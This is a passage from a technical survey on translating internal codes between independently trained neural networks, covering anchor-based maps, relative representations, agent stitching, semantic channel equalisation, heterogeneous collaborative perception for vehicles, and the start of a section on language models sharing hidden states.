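The calculation works for any invertible matrix, so codes could also differ by stretching. Moschella and colleagues found that the angles between vectors stay mostly the same when a network is retrained. But Pandolfo, Stylianopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Over-the-Air Semantic Alignment via Dual Stacked Intelligent Metasurfaces* that networks with different architectures may also stretch some directions more than others.

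### Fitting a map on anchors

Anchors are inputs that both networks have encoded, such as two scouts' views of the same scene. Let xᵢ be the new sender's vector for anchor i, and yᵢ the vector that the receiver expects. Least squares finds the matrix R and the shift b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Rxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖²

If both sets of vectors have a mean of zero, the best b is zero. With the anchors as the columns of two matrices X and Y, the solution is

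R = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

Messages of d numbers need at least d independent anchors, because XXᵀ otherwise has no inverse.

A stricter method, orthogonal Procrustes analysis, allows only rotations and reflections. It factors YXᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V rotate or reflect and Σ stretches, then drops Σ to get R = UVᵀ.

Suppose the sender encodes two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the receiver expects (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Without a shift, both methods find the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates each message by 90 degrees, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6).

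Least squares and rotation give different results when the anchors don't match perfectly. For messages of 100 numbers, least squares fits 10,000 weights. With 100 independent anchors, it can match every anchor exactly, including random differences between the networks that won't recur in other messages. A rotation has only 4,950 degrees of freedom, so it can't fit these random differences as closely.

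### Describing a message by its similarities

Moschella and colleagues avoid fitting a map. They describe each vector by how similar it is to the anchors' vectors in the same network:

r = (cos(m, a₁), cos(m, a₂), …)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the measure that Tessera and colleagues used to compare gradients. The list r, called a relative representation, has one number per anchor. If two networks' codes differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale, both networks give the same similarities for the same input.

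The message (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows what happens to these similarities when the whole space changes.

| Change | Anchors | Message | Similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 and 0.80 |
| Add 1 to both entries | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.8) | 0.93 and 0.97 |
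| Triple the first entry | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.8, 0.8) | 0.91 and 0.41 |
| Square the first entry | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.8) | 0.41 and 0.91 |

Subtracting the average vector removes the shift in the third row. Tripling the first entry is more serious because it makes the message appear closest to the wrong anchor. Least squares can undo the tripling exactly, but a rotation cannot. Pandolfo and colleagues first whiten each network's vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. If the two codes are related by an invertible linear map, whitening leaves only a rotation or reflection between them.

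None of these methods can handle the last row. Squaring leaves both anchors unchanged, so a fitted map would leave the message unchanged too, giving (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.36, 0.8). Because a map can fit the anchors perfectly and still mistranslate a message, a translator should be tested on inputs that were not among its anchors.

Cosine similarity also discards a vector's length, so (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) have the same similarity to any anchor. In the example with two opposite sensors, a message is a single number and its similarity to an anchor can only be 1 or −1, so the receiver would learn which side the target is on but not how far away it is. Least squares without a shift would need just one anchor in this example. For a target at 0.5, the senders report 0.5 and −0.5, so the translator multiplies by −1.

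Moschella and colleagues train decoders to read similarities directly, which rules out decoders that already exist. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, remove this requirement by having the receiver convert the similarities into its own code. It searches for the vector z whose similarities to its own anchors best match those it received:

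ẑ = argmin ‖R(z) − r‖²

Here R(z) is the list of z's cosine similarities to the anchors. A receiver with anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0) that gets 0.6 and 0.8 recovers (−0.8, 0.6), assuming the vector has length 1. Using distances to the anchors instead of cosines preserves the vector's length if there are more anchors than entries in the vector.

One way to choose anchors is to sort the sender's vectors into clusters, pick five images from each cluster and use the average of their vectors as an anchor. The receiver encodes the same images and computes its own averages. In tests with 200 categories of images, these anchors beat randomly chosen ones in almost every case, and accuracy rose with the number of anchors. Some receivers did better with translated messages from another network than with messages from their own encoder, because the other encoder was stronger.

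### Comparing the two methods

The relative method can connect networks that have no common code. Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of word vectors trained on different texts. The two vectors for the same English word had an average cosine of 0.01, which rose to 0.86 after they converted each vector to its similarities with 300 anchor words. They also combined a classifier for English product reviews with a Spanish language model. The same conversion raised its score from 44 to 83 out of 100, compared with about 90 for English. With a Japanese model, the score reached only 66. Anchors taken from Wikipedia instead of reviews worked nearly as well, so anchors need not come from the task.

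Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, compared the methods by connecting classifiers to encoders that the classifiers had not been trained with. They used about as many anchors as there were numbers in a vector. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | Original encoder | No translation | Similarities | Least squares | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
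| Photographs, 10 categories | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Types of question | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Rotations did better than unrestricted least squares in all four tasks, as one would expect with so few anchors. A map with a shift, fitted by gradient descent, did about as well as a rotation, probably because gradient descent stopped before it had fitted the noise. The shift can't be the reason, because Maiorca and colleagues had already centred the vectors.

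Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, use a rotation to connect language models, and other translators convert the features that vehicles exchange.

Methods that also use the shape of each network's space need fewer anchors. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) reports better results than a direct rotation when there are 50 anchors or fewer. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) lines up two spaces without information about which vectors belong to the same input. For identical networks trained on the same data, its alignment often worked about as well as a rotation fitted on 1,024 anchors.

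This can't work when the data are symmetrical. With the two opposite sensors, targets are equally common on both sides, so the set of all messages looks the same after its signs are reversed. A single anchor would be enough to show whether to reverse them.

### Joining encoders to controllers

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than classification because a mistranslation affects what the agent sees next. Ricciardi and colleagues tested both methods by "stitching" the encoder from one trained agent to another agent's controller, the part that chooses actions. The encoder's output then serves as a message.

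Their main environment was CarRacing, a game in which the agent sees a car and track from above. They varied the colour of the grass, the camera's distance and the task. One task penalised speeding, another reordered the actions and a third removed the action of doing nothing. They obtained anchors by replaying the same actions in two versions of the game or by recolouring the images.

Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues trained controllers on similarities in *R3L* (2024). In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), they instead fitted a map between ordinary agents, a method they call SAPS. The table shows average scores for some combinations.

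| Encoder | Controller | No translation | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Red grass | 167 | 787 | 786 |
| Green grass | Blue grass | −4 | 794 | 829 |
| Blue grass | Reordered actions | 138 | 804 | 832 |
| Distant camera | Green grass | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Green grass | Speed limit | 148 | 268 | 764 |

Agents that kept their own encoder scored between 829 and 996, so SAPS came close in most cases. Stitching only partly explains R3L's weak result with the speed limit, because even without stitching, an agent trained on similarities scored 624 in this task, compared with 996 for an ordinary agent. Stitching also saves training time. Four agents, trained in 13 hours, supplied the parts for all 16 combinations of appearance and task, which would have taken 52 hours to train separately.

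SAPS did much worse in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. Under normal gravity, stitched agents averaged between 8 and 52, compared with about 200 for agents trained as a whole. With weaker gravity they scored below −200, only slightly better than without translation. Yet the translated vectors looked accurate in both games, with average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.99 between matching frames. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.92 are 23 degrees apart, and their difference is 40% as long as either vector. Such errors may matter more in LunarLander because a spacecraft that drifts off course can crash, while a car can correct a small steering error on the next frame.

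The result with reordered actions is encouraging for mixed teams because it shows that the receiver's actions can differ from those the encoder trained with. The differences in observation were milder, since all the agents saw the same game through a camera. An encoder trained on green grass had nearly all the information that a controller trained on red grass needed, but a robot with a heat sensor might lack much of it.

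### Matching beliefs

A translator can replace the expected vector with another message that the receiver will understand in the same way. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) used this idea in *Translating Neuralese* to translate between learned messages and English. They treated two messages as equivalent if both led a listener to the same belief about what the speaker sees.

Let x be the speaker's situation and c what the listener already observes. By Bayes' rule, a message z gives the listener the belief

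p(x | z, c) ∝ p(z | x) p(x, c)

To translate z, they choose the message z′ whose belief is closest on average over situations in which z is likely:

q(z, z′) = E[Σₓ p(x | z, c) log(p(x | z, c) / p(x | z′, c))]

This requires examples of each group playing the same game, but nobody has to pair their messages in advance.

Matching beliefs can give a different answer from matching actions. In one example, a listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match a shape's size. One of the three shapes is large and has few sides. The other two, a large hexagon and a small shape, have many sides. The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's language has only "few" and "many".

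"Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", since the listener then gives the right shape a 50% probability. But only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever, even though it creates a false belief. Andreas and colleagues chose to judge translations by beliefs because they wanted people to understand what learned agents were communicating. They also proved that this choice limits the harm to task performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translation error q is at most D, an ideally rational listener loses at most √(2D) on average. For an error of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. For "many", q is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and guarantees nothing.

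One test of the method used a driving game with two cars that could not see each other. Given a translated message from a learned agent, a simulated human listener picked the speaker's situation from two options 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations. In the other direction, learned agents identified the situation behind a human message 61% of the time. When learned agents drove with recorded human partners, 67% of games succeeded with translated messages and 64% with random ones. Agents with a common language succeeded in 71% of games. The translations conveyed some meaning, but messages had little effect on success in this game.

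### Aligning regions of meaning

Researchers in telecommunications developed a related approach called semantic channel equalisation. Ordinary equalisation corrects the distortion that a radio channel adds to a signal, and semantic equalisation also corrects the mismatch between the sender's code and the receiver's.

Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2023), in *Semantic Channel Equalizer*, describe a code as a division of the message space into regions, each with its own meaning. Their sender had trained with a partner that names handwritten digits, so its code has ten regions. Their receiver had trained with another sender to report whether a digit is odd or even, so its code has two. Without translation, the receiver was right 40.4% of the time, worse than guessing, because many of the sender's messages fell into the receiver's region for the opposite answer.

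The translator contains ten linear maps with shifts, one for each digit. Each map moves one of the sender's regions into the matching region of the receiver. For a map T from region P to region Q, the measure of success is the share of P's messages that arrive in Q:

ρ(T) = μ(messages in P that T moves into Q) / μ(P)

Here μ is how often messages occur. Sana and Calvanese Strinati fit the maps with optimal transport, a method for moving one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Before sending a message, the sender estimates which digit it sees and applies the map most likely to put the message in the right region. Each map is linear, but switching between maps lets the translator correct differences that a single linear map could not.

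With noise as strong as the signal, the receiver was right about 90% of the time. A neural network trained as a translator never exceeded 88%, even when it was larger. Aiming messages at the middle of the target region improved accuracy further because noise then seldom pushed a message over the border, but it also erased details such as the digit's style. In the extreme case, the translator becomes a dictionary with one fixed message for "odd" and one for "even".

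*Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati, 2024) applied the method to a game much like Predator-Capture-Prey. One agent sees the whole grid and sends two numbers to another agent, which moves up, down, left or right to reach a treasure. Two pairs trained separately under the same conditions divided the message space differently. The researchers combined the sender from one pair with the receiver from the other and compared two rules for choosing a map between their message spaces. One rule matches regions with the same meaning, and the other picks the map that should lead to the best action, according to the receiver's estimates of return. With either rule, games were nearly as short as those between agents trained together. Choosing by expected return worked better, since the receiver can reach a treasure above and to the right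 equally well by moving up or right first.

The regions have to preserve the information the task requires. In *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024), the same researchers grouped messages by the estimated returns of all four moves. Eight regions worked best, four for situations with one best move and four for situations with two. Four or six regions of this kind did worse than one region per move. With only four of these regions, no message meant "only left", which the receiver needs when the treasure is directly to its left.

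Later work returns to single linear maps but includes the radio link. *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) fits the translator on pairs of examples called semantic pilots, and places it at the sender, the receiver or both. Pandolfo and colleagues instead apply the map to the radio waves as they travel. The waves pass through a stack of panels at each end, and each element of a panel delays them by an adjustable amount. If the stacks act as matrices G₁ and G₂ and the air between them as H, a signal x arrives as G₂HG₁x. They adjust the delays until G₂HG₁ approximates the desired map. In simulations with different image networks, this worked well unless noise was strong. Moving robots would have to readjust the panels as H changed, so they also trained a network to find new settings quickly.

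### Direct translators or a common space

Each translator works in one direction between two codes, so N classes need N(N − 1) direct translators. With a common space, each class needs one translator into the space and one out of it, or 2N in total. Ten classes therefore need 90 direct translators, or 20 with a common space. Adding an eleventh class would require 20 more direct translators, or two more with a common space.

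The common space can consist of similarities to anchors, as in the design by Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues. It can also be the existing code of one class. That class then needs no translators, which reduces the total for ten classes to 18. If all the maps are rotations, the reverse of each is its transpose, so translating directly between ten classes requires fitting only 45 maps, one for each pair.

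Fitting a linear map takes little computation, so the supply of anchors will often matter more than the number of translators. Using similarities to common anchors requires inputs that all ten classes can encode, while a direct translator needs only inputs that its two classes can both encode. A camera and a heat sensor can both detect a fire, and a heat sensor and a microphone can both detect an engine, but there may be few inputs that suit all three. Two direct translators could then link the camera and the microphone through the heat sensor's code, though their errors would add up and messages could carry only what that code can represent.

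### What translation cannot do

A translator cannot restore information that the sender never encoded. A message that encodes a digit can be translated into "odd" or "even" because the digit determines the answer. But a message that encodes only "odd" leaves five possible digits. If all five are equally common, the receiver can name the right one at most 20% of the time, whatever map, anchors or common space the translator uses.

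Translation is also limited by what the receiver's code can express. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) argues that agents with different computational capacities distinguish different situations, so no single set of messages suits them all. If a capturer's former scouts reported only which quarter of the grid held the target, a translator would have to reduce a new scout's exact coordinates to one of four messages. The capturer would need further training to use the full coordinates.

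A third limit is the difficulty of collecting anchors. Replaying the same actions, as in CarRacing, works only if the game is deterministic and both agents can take those actions. A drone and a ground vehicle would have to observe the same scenes at the same time, or a simulator would have to produce both views. Their memories also matter, because an agent's message may depend on what it saw earlier.

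The capturer in Predator-Capture-Prey has no sensor, but translation is still possible because its former scout can encode the anchors in its place. Only the two scouts need to see the same targets. Without the former scout's encoder, there are no expected vectors to fit. The new team could still try messages and see which ones lead to a capture, but that would mean learning from reward again.

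## Vehicles with different sensors that share what they see

A driverless car cannot detect a cyclist behind a parked lorry, but another car or a roadside unit may have a clear view. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units exchange sensor information so that each can locate objects hidden from its own sensors.

Exchanging raw sensor data takes a lot of bandwidth. Finished detections take very little, but they leave out weak evidence, such as a few laser points that might belong to a cyclist. Many systems therefore exchange features, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from sensor data to detections. They usually arrange these features as a map seen from above:

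1. Each vehicle's encoder turns its sensor data into a map with a vector of numbers in every cell.
2. The vehicle sends the map with its own position and heading, and the receiver shifts and rotates the map to fit its own.
3. The receiver's fusion network combines the maps cell by cell.
4. A detection head turns the combined map into boxes around objects.

In *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) used maps of 64 × 128 cells. Each cell is 1.6 metres wide and holds 128 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one map takes up about 4 megabytes, and the sensors supply data for ten maps a second.

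The vehicles' networks learn from labelled data instead of rewards. The labels give the true position of every object in each frame, and researchers can test all methods on the same frames. In a game such as Predator-Capture-Prey, messages change where the agents go and what they observe next, which makes the effect of a bad message harder to isolate. A vehicle can also detect objects by itself, so researchers can compare each method with a vehicle that receives no messages.

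The usual score is average precision, given here from 0 to 100, which is higher when a network finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, divided by the area or volume they cover together, reaches a threshold. For a car 4.5 metres long, a predicted box of the right size can be about 1.5 metres too far forward and still count at a threshold of 0.5, but only about 0.8 metres at 0.7.

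### What mismatched features cost

A laser scanner measures distances directly, while a camera network has to estimate depth before it can place image features on the map. Networks for the same scanner also divide the laser points differently. PointPillars uses vertical columns, while VoxelNet and SECOND use small three-dimensional cells. The resulting maps can have different resolutions and different numbers of values per cell. Map cells that contain objects also have low values in a PointPillars map but high values in a VoxelNet map.

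*Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how much such differences reduce performance on V2XSet, a simulated dataset. The receiver always used the same PointPillars network. Its partners used SECOND, PointPillars with other settings, or the same network as the receiver. The table shows average precision at a threshold of 0.7.

| | Matched partners | Other PointPillars settings | SECOND |
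|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Features merged after simple resizing | 71.2 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| Finished detections merged | 60.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Fusion model retrained on mixed features | – | 48.6 | 64.8 |
| Features adapted by MPDA | 73.4 | 57.6 | 73.3 |

With both kinds of unmatched partner, sharing unadapted features gave worse results than working alone. Teams in which every vehicle used one of the partners' networks scored 70.1 and 77.0, so those networks were not weak. The fusion network had been trained only on matched features, and retraining it on mixed ones was enough to make sharing better than working alone. MPDA, the method of Xu and colleagues, did better still. It learns to resize a partner's feature map and then changes the features until a classifier cannot distinguish them from the receiver's own.

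In *STAMP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found even larger losses among four simulated vehicles with different networks and tasks. Two vehicles had to mark which parts of the map contained fixed or moving objects. When the vehicles shared features without adapting them, these two vehicles' scores fell from 54.8 to 11.4 and from 67.5 to 7.0. The score fell only from 94.1 to 90.9 for a vehicle that detected objects with a laser scanner, and stayed at 39.9 for one that used cameras. Differences in scale may explain this pattern. In published images of the feature maps, the camera vehicle's values were much larger than the others', so they could overwhelm the other vehicles' features, while those features could have little effect on the camera vehicle.

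Sharing without alignment often does worse than working alone, but the result also depends on the fusion network. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception*, report a score of 60.6 for a vehicle working alone. With three different partners and no alignment, it scored 57.8 with a simple fusion network and 66.2 with a more elaborate one.

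Even vehicles with the same network design can have incompatible features. Song, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *HyDRA*, tested this on V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside units. The receiver had one partner trained jointly with it and two trained separately on the same data. Merging all their features unchanged lowered the receiver's score from 38.5 alone to 36.4 at a threshold of 0.5, but raised it from 18.4 to 23.8 at 0.7. The jointly trained partner probably helped, so this test may understate the harm from the other two. Those two had also been trained to detect objects without partners, which may account for part of the mismatch.

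### HEAL trains the newcomer's encoder

HEAL, the method of Lu and colleagues, makes every new type of vehicle learn an existing code:

1. Vehicles of one type train together, which establishes a common feature space.
2. The developers freeze the fusion network and the detection head.
3. The owner of a new type attaches its own encoder to these frozen parts and trains only the encoder, using labelled data from single vehicles.
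4. The new vehicles can then exchange features with all the others.

The fusion network estimates how likely each cell is to contain an object and gives more weight to vehicles with higher estimates. It turns the estimates into weights with softmax, as attention does, and repeats this at three resolutions.

A translator fitted on anchors needs scenes that both agents have encoded. HEAL does not, because it trains the new encoder with labels and the frozen detection head instead of anchors. If the head detects cars from high values, an encoder that produces low values where there is a car gets a large error, whatever sensor it uses. Different features can lead to the same boxes, so this training does not fully determine the code. It also never merges the new vehicle's map with another vehicle's.

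The merged maps nevertheless worked well in tests. Lu and colleagues created OPV2V-H, a simulated dataset with cameras and three grades of laser scanner. They started with one laser-scanner vehicle, then added a camera vehicle, a vehicle with a weaker scanner and another camera vehicle. The detection score at a threshold of 0.7 rose from 60.6 to 81.3, compared with 68.5 for merging finished detections and 75.5 for HM-ViT, which trains all types together. Each new type took about three hours to train, whereas HM-ViT needed more than a day for all four.

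HEAL was also tested on DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings from one vehicle and one roadside unit. At a threshold of 0.5, it scored between 65.8 and 77.0 depending on the pair of sensors and networks, compared with 39.2 without collaboration.

Merging finished detections scored only 34.1 to 37.6 on these recordings, less than working alone. Boxes from different senders have the same format, but their confidence scores may not mean the same thing. One network may be right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9, and another only 60%. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, reduce this problem by having each company calibrate its scores on a public dataset, without revealing its network.

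### STAMP adds an adapter at each end

HEAL changes the newcomer's encoder, on which the vehicle's other functions may depend. STAMP leaves all the vehicles' networks unchanged. It starts by training a separate perception network, called the protocol network, whose features serve as the common format. Each type of vehicle then gets two small networks: an adapter φ from its own features F to the common format, and a reverter ψ back again. With P for the protocol network's features of the same scene, training reduces three differences:

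‖φ(F) − P‖, ‖ψ(P) − F‖ and ‖ψ(φ(F)) − F‖

The first trains the adapter to convert features into the common format, and the second trains the reverter to convert them back. The third checks that features are preserved after both conversions. A camera cannot supply everything in a laser scanner's features, so an exact match may be impossible. STAMP therefore also trains the adapters on the errors in the final task. Dropping either part of the training objective generally made the results worse.

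In the test with four vehicles, STAMP raised the two map-marking scores to 62.4 and 69.0, both higher than the scores achieved alone. The camera vehicle improved most, from 39.9 to 76.0. The best vehicle scored 93.6, slightly below its 94.1 alone. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to the camera vehicle's poor information and suggest letting vehicles form groups of similar ability.

The choice of common format can matter more. When the protocol network was trained to mark only fixed objects, the vehicle that marked fixed objects improved further, to 68.1, but the one that marked moving objects fell to 23.5. Training a network to find roads does little to make it preserve information about cars, and a reverter cannot restore information that the common format omits.

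On V2V4Real, a dataset of real recordings from two vehicles, STAMP scored 59.4 and HEAL 59.5 at a threshold of 0.5, while the first vehicle alone scored 48.3. STAMP's main advantage over HEAL is therefore that it needs fewer resources to add a new type of agent. An adapter and reverter take up about 1 megabyte, and training for each new type takes an average of 2.36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 17.07 hours for existing methods.

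### Interpreting features at the receiver

A common format requires two conversions, and each can lose information. Xia, Yuan and colleagues measured this with an older translator, PnPDA, in *One is Plenty* (2024). Converting VoxelNet features directly to the receiver's code gave a score of 61.9 at a threshold of 0.5. Converting them to another network's code first lowered the score to 43.6.

Their own method, PolyInter, puts a single interpreter at the receiver. Each cell of a map holds a vector, and a channel is one entry of that vector across all cells. The interpreter compares the channels of the two maps and builds each channel of the new map as a weighted mixture of the partner's channels. It then adds learned maps called prompts and uses attention to relate different positions. One prompt is shared by all partners, and another is specific to the partner's type and acts much like a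 class indicator. When a new type joins, the receiver keeps the interpreter fixed and trains only that type's prompt and a small layer that adjusts the map's size.

On the simulated dataset OPV2V, a PolyInter receiver scored 71.9 after learning a new prompt for this type of VoxelNet partner, which it had not trained with before. PnPDA and MPDA scored 61.9 and 58.9, although all their parts were trained for this pair. On DAIR-V2X, with the same fusion network, PolyInter led MPDA by at most 1.1 points at a threshold of 0.5, but by 4.2 to 6.4 points at 0.7. Xia and colleagues do not compare these results with a vehicle working alone, so we can tell which interpreter is better, but not how much the messages help.

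### Regenerating a partner's features

In GenComm, a method by Zhou and colleagues, the sender reduces its features from 128 numbers per cell to two, which mainly indicate where objects are. This shrinks a message 64-fold, to about 66 kilobytes. The receiver then generates a full feature map in its own encoding by adding noise to its own features and removing the noise in three steps, guided by the received message.

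The generator first trains with partners of the receiver's own type, using their actual features as targets. For a partner of another type, only the extractor that produces the two numbers needs further training. The generator can supply typical features for a car at a given position, but it cannot recover details of a particular car that the two numbers leave out.

Vehicles must interpret the data they share in the same way, even when they send only two numbers per cell. With a partner that used a different type of laser scanner, GenComm scored 54.8 at a threshold of 0.7 before this further training and 63.3 after it, compared with 58.5 for a GenComm vehicle working alone.

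Adaptation does not always make a partner useful. In a simulated test by Zhou and colleagues, adding a camera partner scored 59.5 with GenComm and 58.8 with STAMP, hardly more than working alone. MPDA and HEAL's alignment step scored less than working alone, at 55.0 and 52.9. In HEAL's original test, a camera partner raised the score from 60.6 to 72.6. But Zhou and colleagues combined HEAL's alignment with other fusion networks, so they did not test the complete HEAL system.

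### Retraining, disclosure and delay

The methods differ in which companies do the work of adding a new type. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' counts of the weights trained for a simulated test with three newcomers, except that PolyInter's figure is for one newcomer at one receiver.

| | What trains | What companies must share | Weights trained | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | the newcomer's encoder | the common fusion network and detection head | 31.2 million | none |
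| STAMP | the newcomer's adapter and reverter | the protocol network | 1.64 million | 17.9 ms |
| PolyInter | a prompt at each type of receiver | the newcomer's features for labelled scenes | 1.2–4.6 million | one interpreter pass per partner |
| GenComm | an extractor for each pair of sender and receiver types | the receiver's network, or gradients from it | 0.31 million | 20.7 ms |

HEAL and STAMP let a newcomer join without any change to existing members. PolyInter needs a new prompt for every type of receiver, though Xia and colleagues compressed some prompts to between 40,000 and 160,000 weights and still outperformed the older interpreters. GenComm requires a company to train an extractor for every type of receiver it wants to reach, and a vehicle would then have to send a different message to each type.

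*HeteroPROMPT* (2026) objects on privacy grounds that retraining methods such as HEAL require access to the newcomer's weights. But the newcomer's owner can do the training, as HEAL's developers, Lu and colleagues, propose, so only the existing members have to disclose part of their system. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) avoids retraining the encoder by training small prompts on the newcomer's features, though it has so far been tested only on OPV2V-H.

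STAMP discloses the least about any company's own network, because the protocol network can be public. Gao and colleagues tested an attack in which one vehicle sends features designed to mislead another. The attack cut the victim's score from 51.3 to 8.7 when the attacker knew the victim's network, but had little effect on HEAL and STAMP. But they assumed that an attacker in HEAL would not know the victim's fusion network and detection head. HEAL gives both to every member, so the test does not show that HEAL is safe from such an attack.

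Zhou and colleagues train GenComm's extractor on the receiver's detection errors, so the sender's company needs either the receiver's network or the gradients from it. This explains GenComm's entry on sharing in the table. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that commercial competition could prevent companies from agreeing to share either one.

All the measured delays are shorter than the 100 milliseconds between sensor readings, but detection and transmission take additional time. The delays also depend on the test set-up. Zhou and colleagues measured 69.9 milliseconds for MPDA, while its developers report more than 200 frames a second, or less than 5 milliseconds per frame.

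Training data can be a greater obstacle than computing time. STAMP needs two encoders' features for the same scene, but companies usually record at different places and times. *Linking Modality Isolation in Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (2026) presents CodeAlign, which does not need shared scenes. *GT-Space* (2026) builds its common format from labelled objects, so each agent type needs only one adapter. *NegoCollab* (2025) derives a common format from the features of all the initial members. The format is then fixed, so types that join later lose more information than the initial members do.

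### Compatibility tests and real recordings

HyDRA requires no training for newcomers. Each partner sends its features and its detections. The receiver runs the features through its own detection head and compares the resulting boxes with the partner's. If they agree, it merges the features; otherwise, it merges only the detections. The check takes 9.4 milliseconds per partner per frame, and the receiver needs at most ten frames to decide. By contrast, *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (2025) trains an adapter when vehicles meet, which takes 1.5 to 2.4 seconds per partner.

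Song and colleagues compared HyDRA with the other methods on V2X-Real. The receiver had one partner with a matching network design and two with different designs, and all four used laser scanners.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 38.5 | 18.4 |
| Finished detections merged | 43.4 | 23.2 |
| All types trained together | 49.7 | 27.6 |
| MPDA | 49.8 | 30.5 |
| HEAL | 51.0 | 32.6 |
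| GenComm | 50.4 | 33.1 |
| HyDRA | 50.9 | 33.5 |

Every method beat working alone, which is good evidence that adapted features help with real sensor data. The scores of HEAL, GenComm and HyDRA are too close to rank. HyDRA's result shows that a receiver can gain about as much from unmatched partners by merging only their detections as by translating their features, at least when it also has one matched partner. The scores at 0.7 are low partly because they average over vehicles, trucks and pedestrians, and every method scored below 1 for pedestrians.

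Results for unfamiliar partners are more mixed. *Adaptation-Free Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception with Unseen Agent Configurations* (2026) tested several combinations of partner types with one fusion network. At a threshold of 0.5, its method scored between 47.2 and 49.6, MPDA between 44.8 and 51.5, and GenComm between 40.4 and 49.6. The new method's scores varied least, but MPDA scored higher in some combinations.

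Accurate positions can matter more than the choice of method. On DAIR-V2X, Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the vehicles' positions and headings. At the highest noise level, with both methods using the same fusion network, STAMP's score at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 49.4 to 23.2 and GenComm's fell from 46.5 to 19.6. Even when a translator puts two vehicles' maps into the same code, the receiver needs accurate positions and headings to line them up.

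In *INTACT* (2026), the receiver queries its partners about particular places and adds their answers to its own map, instead of translating whole maps. The partners still have to interpret the queries, but they no longer need to convert everything they detect into the receiver's code.

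## Language models that exchange internal states

Language models from different companies can work together by writing and reading text, without the trained adapters that vehicles need to interpret one another's features. A language model is a network that learns from vast amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. This gives language models a common experience that two robots from different manufacturers lack, so even models that have never trained together can use text as a shared message space as soon as they form a team.

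### Standards for messages in text

Computer scientists designed languages for software agents long before such models existed. Two well-known examples are KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, from an industry consortium. Both build on speech act theory, which treats an utterance as an action, such as asking or informing. Each message names its act, for example "ask-one", and the standard defines what the act means. The content varies between systems, so the agents also need a common ontology, which lists the kinds of things they can refer to and how these are related.

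Newer standards do not use a common ontology. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 for exchanges between agents. The standards body Ecma International published a third, the Natural Language Interaction Protocol, in December 2025. These standards fix the form of a message and leave the models to interpret it. If one agent asks another to "check the north side", the receiving model has to work out from context whether this means the north side of a building or of a map.

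When one model sends another a message in text, the message can leave out information the second model needs. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that writes code and tells another model where to insert some text. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol separates paragraphs, so the second model puts the text in the wrong place. The first model's internal vectors contain this information.

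Writing also takes time because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a test with two small models, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, and the whole exchange took 1.6 seconds. Working alone, the receiver answered in 0.3 seconds. Sending internal vectors instead of text reduced the total to 0.45 seconds.

### Why models cannot read each other's vectors

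A language model turns each token into a vector and updates it in a series of layers. These vectors are called hidden states, and the one from the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. In each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every token, which work much like the signature and value in TarMAC's messages. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid processing the earlier text again. Researchers have tried sending hidden states and caches as messages.

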